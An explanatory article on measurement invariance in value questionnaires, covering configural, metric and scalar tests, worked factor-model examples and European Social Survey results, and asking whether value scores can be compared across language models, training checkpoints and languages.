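# Whether value measurements mean the same thing across AI models, checkpoints and languages

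## What is assumed when two value scores are compared?

A questionnaire has measurement invariance when respondents who care equally about something answer in the same way, whichever group they belong to. Survey researchers test for it when they compare countries, because a gap between two national averages is weak evidence of a difference in values if people in the two countries understand the questions differently. The same issue now arises for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give these models value questionnaires, many of them written for people, and use the scores to compare one model with another, a model with an earlier version of itself, or a model's answers in two languages.

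Suppose a developer gives the same questionnaire to two versions of a model, and the second, which has had extra training in following instructions, scores higher on benevolence, the value of caring for the people one is close to. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in their review *Large language model psychometrics*, where larger and more heavily aligned models (those trained more to behave as people want) generally score higher on socially desirable dimensions.

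One explanation is that the training changed the model's disposition, so that it now gives more weight to the welfare of close others and would do so when advising a user as well as when filling in a questionnaire.

Another possibility is that the items now mean something else to the model. The questionnaire describes a person and asks how much that person is like "you". A model that only predicts text may answer as some unnamed member of the public would. After training as an assistant, it may answer as an AI system whose job is to help. An item can also mean different things to different groups of people. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) discusses a survey item about giving people more say in government decisions. In most of the samples he examined, people who chose it tended to value independence and tolerance. In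 Israel, the people who endorsed it most strongly were those who valued conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz suspects this was because conservative groups were protesting at the time that the government ignored their views.

The later version of the model may also use the answer scale differently, even if its disposition and its reading of the items haven't changed. Schwartz observed that some people rate most values as highly important while others keep to the middle of the scale. A common correction is to subtract each respondent's average over all items from their score on each value. Suppose the earlier version of the model scores 4.2 on benevolence and 3.6 on average, and the later version scores 5.0 and 4.4. The raw benevolence score has risen by 0.8, but the corrected score is 0.6 for both versions. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*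 (2026) applies this correction to models because they may differ in expressive style.

Subtracting a respondent's average rating from each score corrects the scores when the respondent shifts every answer by the same amount. If training raises only the answers that sound admirable, the corrected score for benevolence still rises, just as it would if the model's disposition had changed. Each corrected score also depends on all the other ratings, so if a model rates power lower than before and changes nothing else, its corrected score for benevolence rises.

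### Constructs, items and scores

Benevolence is a construct, something a questionnaire is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Researchers observe answers to items, the individual questions or statements in the questionnaire. They usually average the answers to the items written for one construct to get a score. Inferring a respondent's benevolence from that score depends on how the items relate to the construct in that respondent.

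With language models, it is not obvious what the construct is. Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an inner psychological state. This avoids the question of whether a model can value anything, but to call one model more benevolent than another, a researcher still needs items that measure the same pattern in both.

### Schwartz's values and the World Values Survey

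The two dominant value concepts in social research are Schwartz's basic human values and the concept that Ronald Inglehart introduced and Christian Welzel extended, according to *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research* (Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz, 2012). Studies of language models draw on both.

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derived ten values from individuals' biological needs, the demands of social interaction and what groups need to survive. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict.

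| Broader group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
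| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

His Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values indirectly. Each item is a short portrait of a person. A benevolence item, for example, describes someone to whom it is important to look after those close to them. Respondents rate how much the person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". There are versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, and the longest also distinguishes 19 narrower values. Each version exists in at least 35 languages. For the two longer versions, a translator works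 from an annotated English text, a second bilingual person translates the result back into English without having seen the original, and Schwartz comments on the outcome, usually over at least three rounds. This procedure guards against faulty wording, but it can't guarantee that respondents in two languages use the six answers in the same way.

The World Values Survey is a programme of national surveys on social, political, moral and cultural questions, repeated in waves, the seventh of which ran from 2017 to 2022. Inglehart and Welzel summarised the survey's results on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and participation. Researchers now commonly use the survey to assess AI systems.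 For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions derived from it to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, under 13 combinations of language and country.

A position on one of these axes doesn't convert into a score on one of Schwartz's values. The questions also differ, since a well-known battery of Inglehart's asks which goals a country should pursue, while the PVQ asks about personal goals. Schwartz objects that answers to items like Inglehart's change with circumstances, and cites an experiment that replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". The change raised or lowered the number of people counted as materialists, depending on whether unemployment or inflation was high.

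### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. To administer a questionnaire, researchers write a prompt with the instructions, one or more items and the answer options. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, asked six models to rate all 57 PVQ portraits in one session, from 1 to 6 and without explanation, and ran each version of the prompt 300 times. Other researchers skip the written answer and read the probability of each option directly. If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, its expected answer is 5.3. Averaging many sampled answers gives about the same figure if the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely option nearly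 every time and scores 5. The order of the options also affects the answer, so *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presents the scale in both directions and averages the results.

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to instructions, and continues with preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. This produces an instruction-tuned model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during training, so researchers can put the same questions to several checkpoints and see how the scores change. The conditions may still differ slightly, because a base model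 often needs an extra cue before it will answer a question.

### Comparing models, checkpoints and languages

Published claims about the values of language models mostly compare different models, different checkpoints of a model, or one model's answers in different languages.

*Value Portrait* (2025) is a typical comparison between models. It measured Schwartz's values and found significantly higher benevolence in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also compared models with people. They placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents of the World Values Survey in a common space of Schwartz's ten values, and concluded that advanced models share a narrow, idealised set of values outside the human range. Most models were farther from the closest country than any two countries were from each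 other. Differences in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance, and differences in spread for the rest. A habit of choosing high or low answers would shift those averages, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that models and people use the answer scales in the same way.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints and reports that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that ordinary preference optimization rarely changes them. The researchers asked models 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, instead of using a questionnaire, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. The study therefore measures stances on topics, not Schwartz's values. One small model, fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, became much more neutral on immigration within the first tenth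 of its training. Bhatia and colleagues attribute such neutrality to the training data, which came from conversations with an earlier chatbot that tended to give neutral, refusal-like replies. Even without an answer scale, then, it is still hard to tell whether a model that has picked up this habit holds more moderate views or has only learned a way of answering.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. Its answers in Chinese showed a more interdependent social orientation, meaning more emphasis on ties to others, and a more holistic style of thinking. According to MIT Sloan's summary, they collected 100 answers per measure in each language and found the same pattern in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Neither social orientation nor thinking style is one of Schwartz's ten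 values, although reports of such results often refer to cultural values in general. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the claim about language.

### Reliability, equality and invariance

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Schwartz reports two studies in which students completed the PVQ twice. Their benevolence scores correlated at 0.82 in Israel, where the tests were two weeks apart, and at 0.62 in Germany, where they were six weeks apart. With models, researchers repeat the prompt, reword it or reorder the options, and check whether the answers stay the same.

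A model can pass all of these checks and still have scores that can't be compared with another model's. For example, two equally benevolent models could both be perfectly reliable, but one answers 4 every time and the other answers 5 every time because it tends to choose higher numbers on the scale.

In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave the Values Survey Module, Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures, to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text. They collected 288,000 answers under eight formulations of the request. The difference between the answers JEV gave as Saudi and as American personas kept its direction in all eight, but it was smaller in Arabic than in English, mainly because of the language of the items. More repetitions would not show whether the model expresses a smaller cultural difference in Arabic or the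 Arabic items register the same difference more weakly.

Similar scores don't establish invariance either. Two models may both score 5 even though one has the stronger disposition, because that model avoids the ends of the scale. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) had ten American and Chinese models choose between actions that express different Schwartz values. It found correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair of models and described a "culturally invariant pattern of value enactment", where "invariant" means that the results were alike. A correlation between two profiles also ignores differences in their overall level. On the PVQ, for example, models and people ranked the values similarly, but the models gave higher ratings overall. Scores can still differ when measurement invariance holds, and the invariance is what would justify interpreting that as a difference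 in values.

A stable ranking of models is closer to what a comparison needs, but it can also mislead. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) scored twenty models on versions of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, using scenarios with two defensible options. The order of the models held up well across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even where absolute scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. But each scenario always presented its options in the same order. An automatic check could identify the option that raised the score in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. A pilot had found no substantial effect of option order, but no record survives of its size or which models it covered. A model that tended to pick the second option could therefore score high on both axes and keep its high rank in every condition.

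## How do the configural, metric and scalar tests work?

Measurement invariance has an exact definition. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took it from earlier work by Gideon Mellenbergh. Call the answers to the items X, the latent variable behind them W, and the respondent's group V. The items are invariant with respect to the grouping if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

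for all values of x, w and v. F is a probability distribution. The left side describes the answers of respondents in group v who have the latent value w, and the right side describes the answers of everyone with that latent value. When the two are equal, a researcher who already knows how much a respondent values benevolence learns nothing more about the answers from knowing the respondent's group.

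The groups may still differ in benevolence itself. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, use "impact" for a difference in scores that comes from a difference in the trait, and "bias" for a difference that remains between people with the same level of the trait. Meredith also points out that a test may be invariant across one grouping but not another, so a questionnaire that is invariant across English and Arabic may not be invariant across the checkpoints of a language model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the definition of invariance to comparisons between people and language models. They add that researchers can't assume invariance between two language models either, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data.

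Nobody observes w, so researchers can't check the definition directly. They need a statistical model of how the latent variable produces the answers.

### The factor model

The usual choice is the factor model:

y = ν + Λη + ε

Here y is the list of a respondent's answers, ν the intercepts, Λ the loadings and η the respondent's value on the latent variable. The residual ε covers everything else that affects an answer, including chance. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, explain the equation as a regression with an unobserved predictor and warn against confusing the latent variable with the construct. The latent variable is a quantity in the analyst's model, and a good fit doesn't by itself show that this quantity is benevolence.

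The factor model implies what the averages and covariances of the answers should be in each group. Residuals average zero, so the item means μ in a group depend on its intercepts, its loadings and its latent mean α:

μ = ν + Λα

The covariances Σ depend on the loadings, the variance ψ of the latent variable and the residual variances Θ:

Σ = ΛψΛ′ + Θ

For two different items, the second equation gives a covariance equal to the product of their loadings and ψ. If both loadings are 0.8 and ψ is 1, the covariance is 0.64. Software searches for the parameter values that bring the implied means and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones.

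Covariances help estimate the loadings, but the intercepts and latent means have to be estimated from the item averages, and there are too few averages. Three items in two groups give six averages for estimating six intercepts and two latent means. A researcher can fix one latent mean at an arbitrary number, because the latent variable has no natural zero point, but that still leaves seven unknowns. Unless at least one intercept is the same in both groups, the averages can't show how much of a gap between the groups comes from the latent variable.

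### What each level constrains

Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis fits the factor model to all groups at once and adds equality constraints in steps. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) describes the levels of invariance and the comparisons each one permits.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
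| Configural | Which items belong to which latent variable | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Latent means |
| Strict | The residual variances as well | The same as at the scalar level |

At the configural level, the loadings and intercepts may take any value in each group. Researchers check that the factor model fits acceptably in every group and that every item has a reasonably strong standardized loading, which Leitgöb and colleagues put at about 0.3 to 0.4 or more. If the items for tradition and conformity formed two latent variables in one language but one in another, the comparison would stop at this level.

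Equal loadings give the latent variable the same unit in every group. Wu and colleagues show what happens when loadings differ, using an item with a loading of 1.0 in the United States and 0.5 in Japan, and an intercept of zero in both. An answer of 2 then corresponds to a latent value of 2 for an American respondent and 4 for a Japanese one. With equal loadings, a researcher can test whether benevolence rises with age by the same amount in both countries. Group means still can't be compared because the zero points may differ, as they do between the Celsius and Kelvin scales, whose degrees are the same size. If the intercepts are equal too, the means can be compared.

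Researchers disagree about when the strict level is needed. Meredith considers it essential when a test decides who gets a job or a university place, since two equally able applicants can have different chances if the test is noisier for one applicant's group. Wu and colleagues want it for every comparison. Leitgöb and colleagues observe that most applied studies skip it, because unequal residual variances do not directly affect whether latent means are comparable.

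### A worked example

Suppose three benevolence items each have an intercept of 1.0 and a loading of 0.8, and two groups both have a latent mean of 4. Each item then averages 1.0 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 in both groups, so the scale score, which is the average of the three items, also averages 4.2 in both.

Suppose the third item's intercept rises to 2.2 in the second group, perhaps because its wording sounds more admirable in that group's language. The item's average becomes 2.2 + 3.2 = 5.4, and the scale mean becomes (4.2 + 4.2 + 5.4) / 3 = 4.6. Anyone comparing scale means would report a rise of 0.4, although the latent mean is still 4.

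The next example has a difference in loadings. The intercept is back at 1.0, and the third loading is halved to 0.4 in the second group. This time the second group really is more benevolent, with a latent mean of 5. The first two items average 5.0 and the third averages 1.0 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.0, so the scale mean is 4.33. It has risen by 0.13, compared with 0.8 if the loadings were equal.

That shortfall combines two effects. The weaker loading lowers the third item's average at every positive latent value, so the second group would have scored only 3.67 at a latent mean of 4. The scale is also less sensitive in the second group, where one more unit of benevolence raises the score by (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.67 points, compared with 0.8 in the first group. It will therefore understate any later change there by a sixth.

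| Case | Latent mean | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Scale mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Second group, one intercept raised to 2.2 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Second group, one loading halved | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.33 |
| Second group, every intercept raised to 1.4 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A scalar test can detect the raised intercept because the three items imply different latent means. If the analyst forces all intercepts to be equal, the model can raise the second group's averages only by raising its latent mean. When the items are equally noisy, the best-fitting latent mean is 4.5, which implies an average of 4.6 for every item. The observed averages are 4.2, 4.2 and 5.4, so the constrained model fits badly. The last row of the table has the same scale mean, but its items all imply a single latent mean.

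### Deciding whether a level holds

Two models are nested when one is the other with extra constraints. The metric model is the configural model with equal loadings, and the scalar model is the metric model with equal intercepts. Adding constraints can never improve the fit, so researchers test whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain.

The traditional test compares the chi-square statistics of two nested models. Each statistic is the model's remaining misfit multiplied by one less than the sample size. If the constraints are true, the difference between the two statistics follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the constraints remove parameters. In the example with three items and two groups, the scalar step replaces three separate intercepts with one free latent mean, a net reduction of two parameters. The constraints are therefore rejected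 at the 5% level if the difference exceeds 5.99.

The chi-square difference grows with sample size, so with a large enough sample the test will reject almost any constraint. Suppose the third intercept differs by 0.12 between groups, which moves the scale mean by 0.04, and each item has a residual variance of 1. With 100 respondents per group, the expected chi-square difference is about 2.5, well below the threshold for rejection. With 10,000 per group it is about 50, although the bias in the scale mean is still 0.04.

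Researchers therefore turned to fit indices, which describe how large the misfit is. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures a model against a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of the baseline)

A CFI of 1 indicates a perfect fit. In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold used simulations of two groups to test 20 fit indices. They recommended the change in CFI, along with two less familiar indices, because it didn't depend on sample size or model complexity. Under the rule that became standard, a level fails if CFI falls by more than about 0.01 when the analyst adds its constraints.

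Wu and colleagues got very different results from the chi-square difference and the change in CFI when they compared mathematics proficiency, not values, between seven countries in an international study of eighth-grade students. For Australia and South Korea, with 1,253 students, making the loadings equal raised chi-square by 18.6, above their cut-off of 11.07, but lowered CFI by only 0.01. Making the intercepts equal as well raised chi-square by another 169 and lowered CFI by 0.03, which fails both criteria. Across all 21 pairs of countries, the chi-square difference rejected equal loadings in 19 pairs and the CFI rule rejected them in two. Seven pairs, all of culturally similar countries, reached scalar invariance by the CFI rule, and none did by the chi-square difference.

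The 0.01 cut-off is a convention based on simulations, since the sampling distribution of the index is unknown. Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that violated invariance and found that a much stricter limit of 0.002 generally performed well (*Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*). The criterion also seems to affect what gets published. Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed psychological research in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* and found that tests that report fit indices tend to reach higher levels of invariance.

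Another weakness is that the configural model may already fit poorly, even if CFI changes little when the constraints are added. For example, *More than just noise*, a comparison of attentive and careless survey respondents, starts from a configural CFI of 0.878, below the usual minimum of 0.90, and accepts it as an adequate reference point. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects that researchers routinely neglect to test the configural model properly. If the model describes neither group well, finding equal loadings means little. The configural test could not guard against this in the three-item example, because a single latent variable can reproduce almost any pattern of covariances among three items.

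### Partial invariance and the anchor item

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data. When it fails, researchers often free the intercepts or loadings of the items that cause the failure and keep the others equal, which gives partial invariance. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed. The common rule asks for at least two items per latent variable with equal loadings and intercepts. Some studies have found that too few, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, but a detailed simulation from 2019 found partial invariance sufficient under a range of conditions. A comparison that follows the rule can depend on very few items. In *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support*, the researchers freed all but two intercepts on the autonomy support scale, so their estimate of the gap between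 parents and adolescents on that scale depends on those two items.

In the worked example, freeing the third intercept removes the apparent rise. The other two items average 4.2, which gives the second group a latent mean of (4.2 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 4. But the raw scale mean is still 4.6. Aichholzer (2015), in *Controlling acquiescence bias in measurement invariance tests*, notes that comparing summed scores requires full scalar invariance. Studies of language models mostly compare averages of raw answers, so partial invariance only helps if the researchers report estimated latent means instead.

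The result also depends on which items the analyst chooses as anchors. The analyst assumes that an anchor's parameters are equal across groups, which ties the groups' scales together. If the third item is the anchor for the same data, its average of 5.4 in the second group implies a latent mean of (5.4 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 5.5. The first two items then need intercepts of −0.2 in that group to reproduce their averages of 4.2. This explanation, in which benevolence rose by 1.5 and two items became harder to agree with, fits the data exactly as well as the explanation in which one item became easier to agree with.

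Most analysts would choose the explanation that requires fewer biased items, which is sensible if bias is unusual. But when two items are biased and one is sound, this choice can lead them to treat the sound item as the biased one. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists three common ways to search for biased items. Modification indices estimate how much chi-square would fall if the analyst released a given constraint, direct comparison tests differences in parameters between groups, and the alignment method looks for a solution in which most items differ very little between groups.

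Knowing which item differs doesn't explain why it differs. Meredith separates the factor that all the items share from specific factors that each affect only one item. A real group difference in a specific factor may look the same as bias in the item. For example, if one benevolence item mentions lending money, a group that lends more readily would have a higher intercept on it even if everyone reads the question the same way.

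### Thresholds for ordinal answers

The factor model treats answers as continuous, but the PVQ offers six options. Many researchers ignore this discrepancy. A more exact approach assumes that each respondent has a continuous reaction to the item, which five thresholds divide into the six answers. The factor model then describes the reaction, and invariance requires equal thresholds as well as equal loadings.

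Thresholds are a natural way to describe a respondent who avoids the ends of the scale. Suppose two respondents' reactions to an item both average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The first respondent answers 6, the highest option, whenever the reaction exceeds 5.5, about 31% of the time. The second answers 6 only when it exceeds 6.5, about 7% of the time. A single intercept can't represent this habit, because the habit affects only the most extreme answer and not the middle of the scale.

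Analysts may constrain the thresholds before the other parameters. *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18 (BSI-18)* follows that order with a German questionnaire on psychological distress. When the researchers compared men and women, CFI changed by no more than 0.001 at any step. To compare raw averages of ordinal answers, a researcher also needs equal residual variances, because reactions in a group with a wider spread cross some thresholds more often, even if the group's average reaction is the same.

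### Differential item functioning

Psychologists who design ability tests usually look at the same problem one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning when people with the same latent value, but from different groups, have different chances of giving an answer. For yes-or-no items, a standard model from item response theory gives the probability of a "yes" at latent value t as

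P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(t − b)])

The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises with the latent value, and it corresponds to a loading. The difficulty b is the latent value at which the probability reaches one half, and it acts like an intercept. If only b differs between groups, the item is easier for one group at every latent value, which is called uniform differential item functioning. If a differs, the gap between groups varies with the latent value and may change sign. This is non-uniform differential item functioning, and it corresponds to a failure of metric invariance.

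Factor analysts can test for the uniform kind by adding a direct effect of group membership on each item. In the worked example, this effect would be 1.2 for the third item and zero for the others. Leitgöb and colleagues report that the method needs smaller samples than a multi-group analysis. But its standard version assumes equal loadings, so a good fit is not evidence that the loadings are equal.

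Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China. They showed that groups can be compared even when some items function differently between them, as long as other items supply a common scale.

Such items are sometimes worth keeping. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a questionnaire that measures height with items such as "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman and a man of the same height may answer differently, because each pictures a team of their own sex. The item is therefore a biased measure of absolute height but an unbiased measure of height relative to one's own sex. The portraits in the PVQ can also be read in absolute or relative terms, since someone deciding whether a helpful person is "like me" may be thinking of how helpful their neighbours are.

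### Bias that affects every item

All these methods find a biased item by comparing it with other items, so they have trouble when the bias is in all of them. Suppose respondents in the second group have the same latent mean α as before but tend to agree with everything, which raises their intercepts. If the increase on each item is its loading multiplied by some number δ, the item means become

μ = (ν + Λδ) + Λα = ν + Λ(α + δ)

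The right-hand side is also what the factor model implies for a group with the original intercepts and a latent mean higher by δ. The covariances can't distinguish this group from one with shifted intercepts, since adding a constant to an answer doesn't change them. The scalar model therefore fits perfectly and gives the wrong latent mean.

In the last row of the worked example, every intercept rises by 0.4. All the loadings are 0.8, so the estimated latent mean rises by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, from 4 to 4.5. If one loading were 0.4 in both groups, a latent rise of 0.5 would raise that item by only 0.2, not the observed 0.4. Unequal loadings therefore create a mismatch that the test can detect, but the mismatch is smaller than the bias, and a global fit index may miss it.

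Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey items regardless of their content, varies between populations. *Clusters of cultures* cites a finding that it is more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Aichholzer describes a study of an attitude scale in which different ways of administering the survey produced different mean scores. The differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for response styles.

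Reverse-keyed items can help detect a general tendency to agree. If the third item instead had an intercept of 6.0 and a loading of −0.8, it would average 2.8 at a latent mean of 4. A real increase in benevolence to 4.5 would raise the first two items to 4.6 and lower this one to 2.4. A general tendency to agree that added 0.4 points to every item would also raise the first two to 4.6, but it would raise the reversed item to 3.2, and no single latent mean can explain all three averages.

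If a scale has equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, the bias also cancels out of the total score once the researcher flips the reversed answers, as *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* points out for a balanced personality questionnaire. But the cancellation can hide a serious problem. Sühr and colleagues note that a respondent who gives the same answer to every item can get an average near the middle of such a scale, where human averages often lie, and that researchers have observed this pattern in instruction-tuned language models.

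Even with a balanced scale, an invariance test may not detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items. Aichholzer examined two fully balanced personality questionnaires, answered by 3,118 Germans and 5,427 Americans, and compared people with different levels of education. He ran the tests with and without a second latent variable that loads equally on every item to capture acquiescence. Contrary to his expectations, including this variable made little difference to the level of invariance the questionnaires reached, and he concluded that invariance tests are not a suitable way to detect acquiescence. Researchers who suspect acquiescence therefore have to estimate it separately.

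That is difficult with the PVQ because every portrait describes someone who holds the value in question, so there are no reverse-keyed items. Subtracting each respondent's average rating removes a uniform shift, but it would also remove a real rise in all ten values.

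## What did cross-national value surveys find when they ran the tests?

Researchers compared the values of nations for decades before they routinely tested whether their questions were comparable. In 1971, Karl Jöreskog described how to fit a factor model to several populations at once, the same year Inglehart published an article on value change in Europe. But when Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz reviewed the evidence for Schwartz's theory in *Bringing Values Back In* (2008), they found no strict tests of measurement invariance, though the evidence by then came from 67 nations. They wrote that comparative survey research typically assumed that questions had equivalent meanings.

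### Twenty countries in the European Social Survey

The European Social Survey interviews representative national samples every two years. Its first round, in 2002 and 2003, included the 21-item PVQ, which has two portraits for each value and a third for universalism. Thousands of researchers had begun using the survey's data before Davidov and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 39,596 respondents in 20 countries.

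Researchers first fitted the factor model separately in each country. Every item had a loading of at least 0.4 on its intended value. But in every country, at least two pairs of values correlated so strongly that the model couldn't separate them. Merging these pairs left eight values in countries such as Denmark and Spain, and only five in Greece, Hungary and Slovenia. Of the 61 merged pairs, 59 were neighbours on Schwartz's circle, which fits his view that neighbouring values share a motivation. Because of these strong correlations, the short questionnaire often can't support separate claims about, say, tradition and conformity.

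For the joint analysis, the researchers merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. The resulting seven-value model had a CFI of 0.879, below the usual minimum of 0.90. They then added five loadings by letting four items load on additional values. For example, the portrait of someone who wants to be rich loaded negatively on universalism and benevolence. CFI rose to 0.914, and the researchers accepted configural invariance. Because they found the extra loadings by searching the same data, the improved fit is weaker evidence than if they had specified the model in advance. However, four of the five extra loadings were significant again in the next round of the survey.

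Making the loadings equal lowered CFI to 0.905, a drop just within the limit of 0.01. Making the intercepts equal as well lowered it to 0.816, a drop about nine times the limit, so Davidov and colleagues rejected scalar invariance. With these results, a researcher could compare how strongly security values predict attitudes to immigration across the 20 countries, but couldn't rank the countries by how much their people value security.

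Comparing fewer countries sometimes worked. The researchers let the intercepts of five items differ between Denmark and Spain and reached an acceptable CFI of 0.92. These items describe people who are modest, behave properly, believe in equal treatment, are loyal to their friends or want to be very successful. With this adjustment, Spaniards attached more importance than Danes to security (by 0.91 points) and to power and achievement (by 0.42), and less to hedonism (by 0.40). The other values differed by 0.12 or less.

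The large gap in security depends on two portraits, one of someone who wants secure surroundings and one of someone who wants a strong state. The portraits have almost identical loadings in the 20-country model, so the test could not detect a response bias that raised Spanish answers to both equally.

Researchers also can't build a ranking by combining such pairs. Danes were comparable with both Spaniards and Belgians on all seven values, but Belgians and Spaniards were comparable with each other on only five. Each pair may need a different set of free intercepts, so the comparisons don't share a scale.

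### The second round and a longer questionnaire

Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, tested the same seven-value model on the survey's second round, which covered 25 countries in 2004 and 2005. The model failed at the configural level. In 11 countries, at least one further pair of values could not be separated. Across the other 14, the model reached metric invariance but again failed the scalar test.

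The number of separable values also changed within countries, falling from eight to five in Spain and rising from six to eight in Poland, although the items were the same. Davidov called the instability surprising. Most values are measured by only two items, so a small change in a few correlations may determine whether the model can separate two values.

More items might therefore help. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave the 40-item version to 602 people in Germany and 602 in Poland, mostly students, and tested each of Schwartz's four broader groups of values separately. None of the four showed full scalar invariance. The fall in CFI ranged from 0.013 for self-transcendence to 0.154 for conservation. After freeing some intercepts, they judged nine of the ten values comparable, all except stimulation. With the 21 items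 closest to the European Social Survey's version, they could compare only seven.

### The same country two years later

Comparisons within a country went much better. Davidov compared the first two rounds within each of the 19 countries that took part in both. Nine countries passed the metric and scalar tests with the original seven-value model. The other ten passed after he modified the model, and in eight of them the changes included merging more values. Making the intercepts equal never lowered CFI by more than 0.009.

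| Comparison | CFI, equal loadings | CFI, equal intercepts too | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 countries, first round (Davidov and colleagues) | 0.905 | 0.816 | 0.089 |
| 14 countries, second round (Davidov) | 0.903 | 0.794 | 0.109 |
| German and Polish samples, conservation values (Cieciuch and Davidov) | 0.914 | 0.760 | 0.154 |
| Germany, first and second rounds (Davidov) | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.003 |
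| Great Britain, first and second rounds (Davidov) | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.009 |

The estimated averages hardly moved either. Of 122 changes between the rounds, 53 were statistically significant, but only three exceeded 0.2 points.

The contrast may arise because little changes when a survey returns to the same country after two years. The translation is the same, and most people still live with the same institutions and customs. The number of groups may also explain part of the contrast, since comparing 14 countries imposes many more constraints than comparing two rounds. But that explanation is less likely, because the German and Polish samples failed the test even though they were also just two groups.

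Two checkpoints of a language model can also answer the same questions in the same language. But the parallel is limited, because fine-tuning may change how a model reads and answers questions far more than two years change how a population does.

### The World Values Survey

Welzel's later version of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes measures secular values and emancipative values. The emancipative values index combines 12 survey items into four components. Autonomy covers the qualities people want children to learn, such as independence. Equality covers women's access to jobs, education and political leadership. Choice covers acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and voice covers freedom of speech and having a say in public decisions.

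In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether these value orientations are comparable between nations. When they fitted the model of emancipative values to all 98 countries at once, the estimation did not converge. They presented results for four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three Western ones and sub-Saharan Africa. Their findings cast doubt on the measurement of both axes, emancipative values and secular values.

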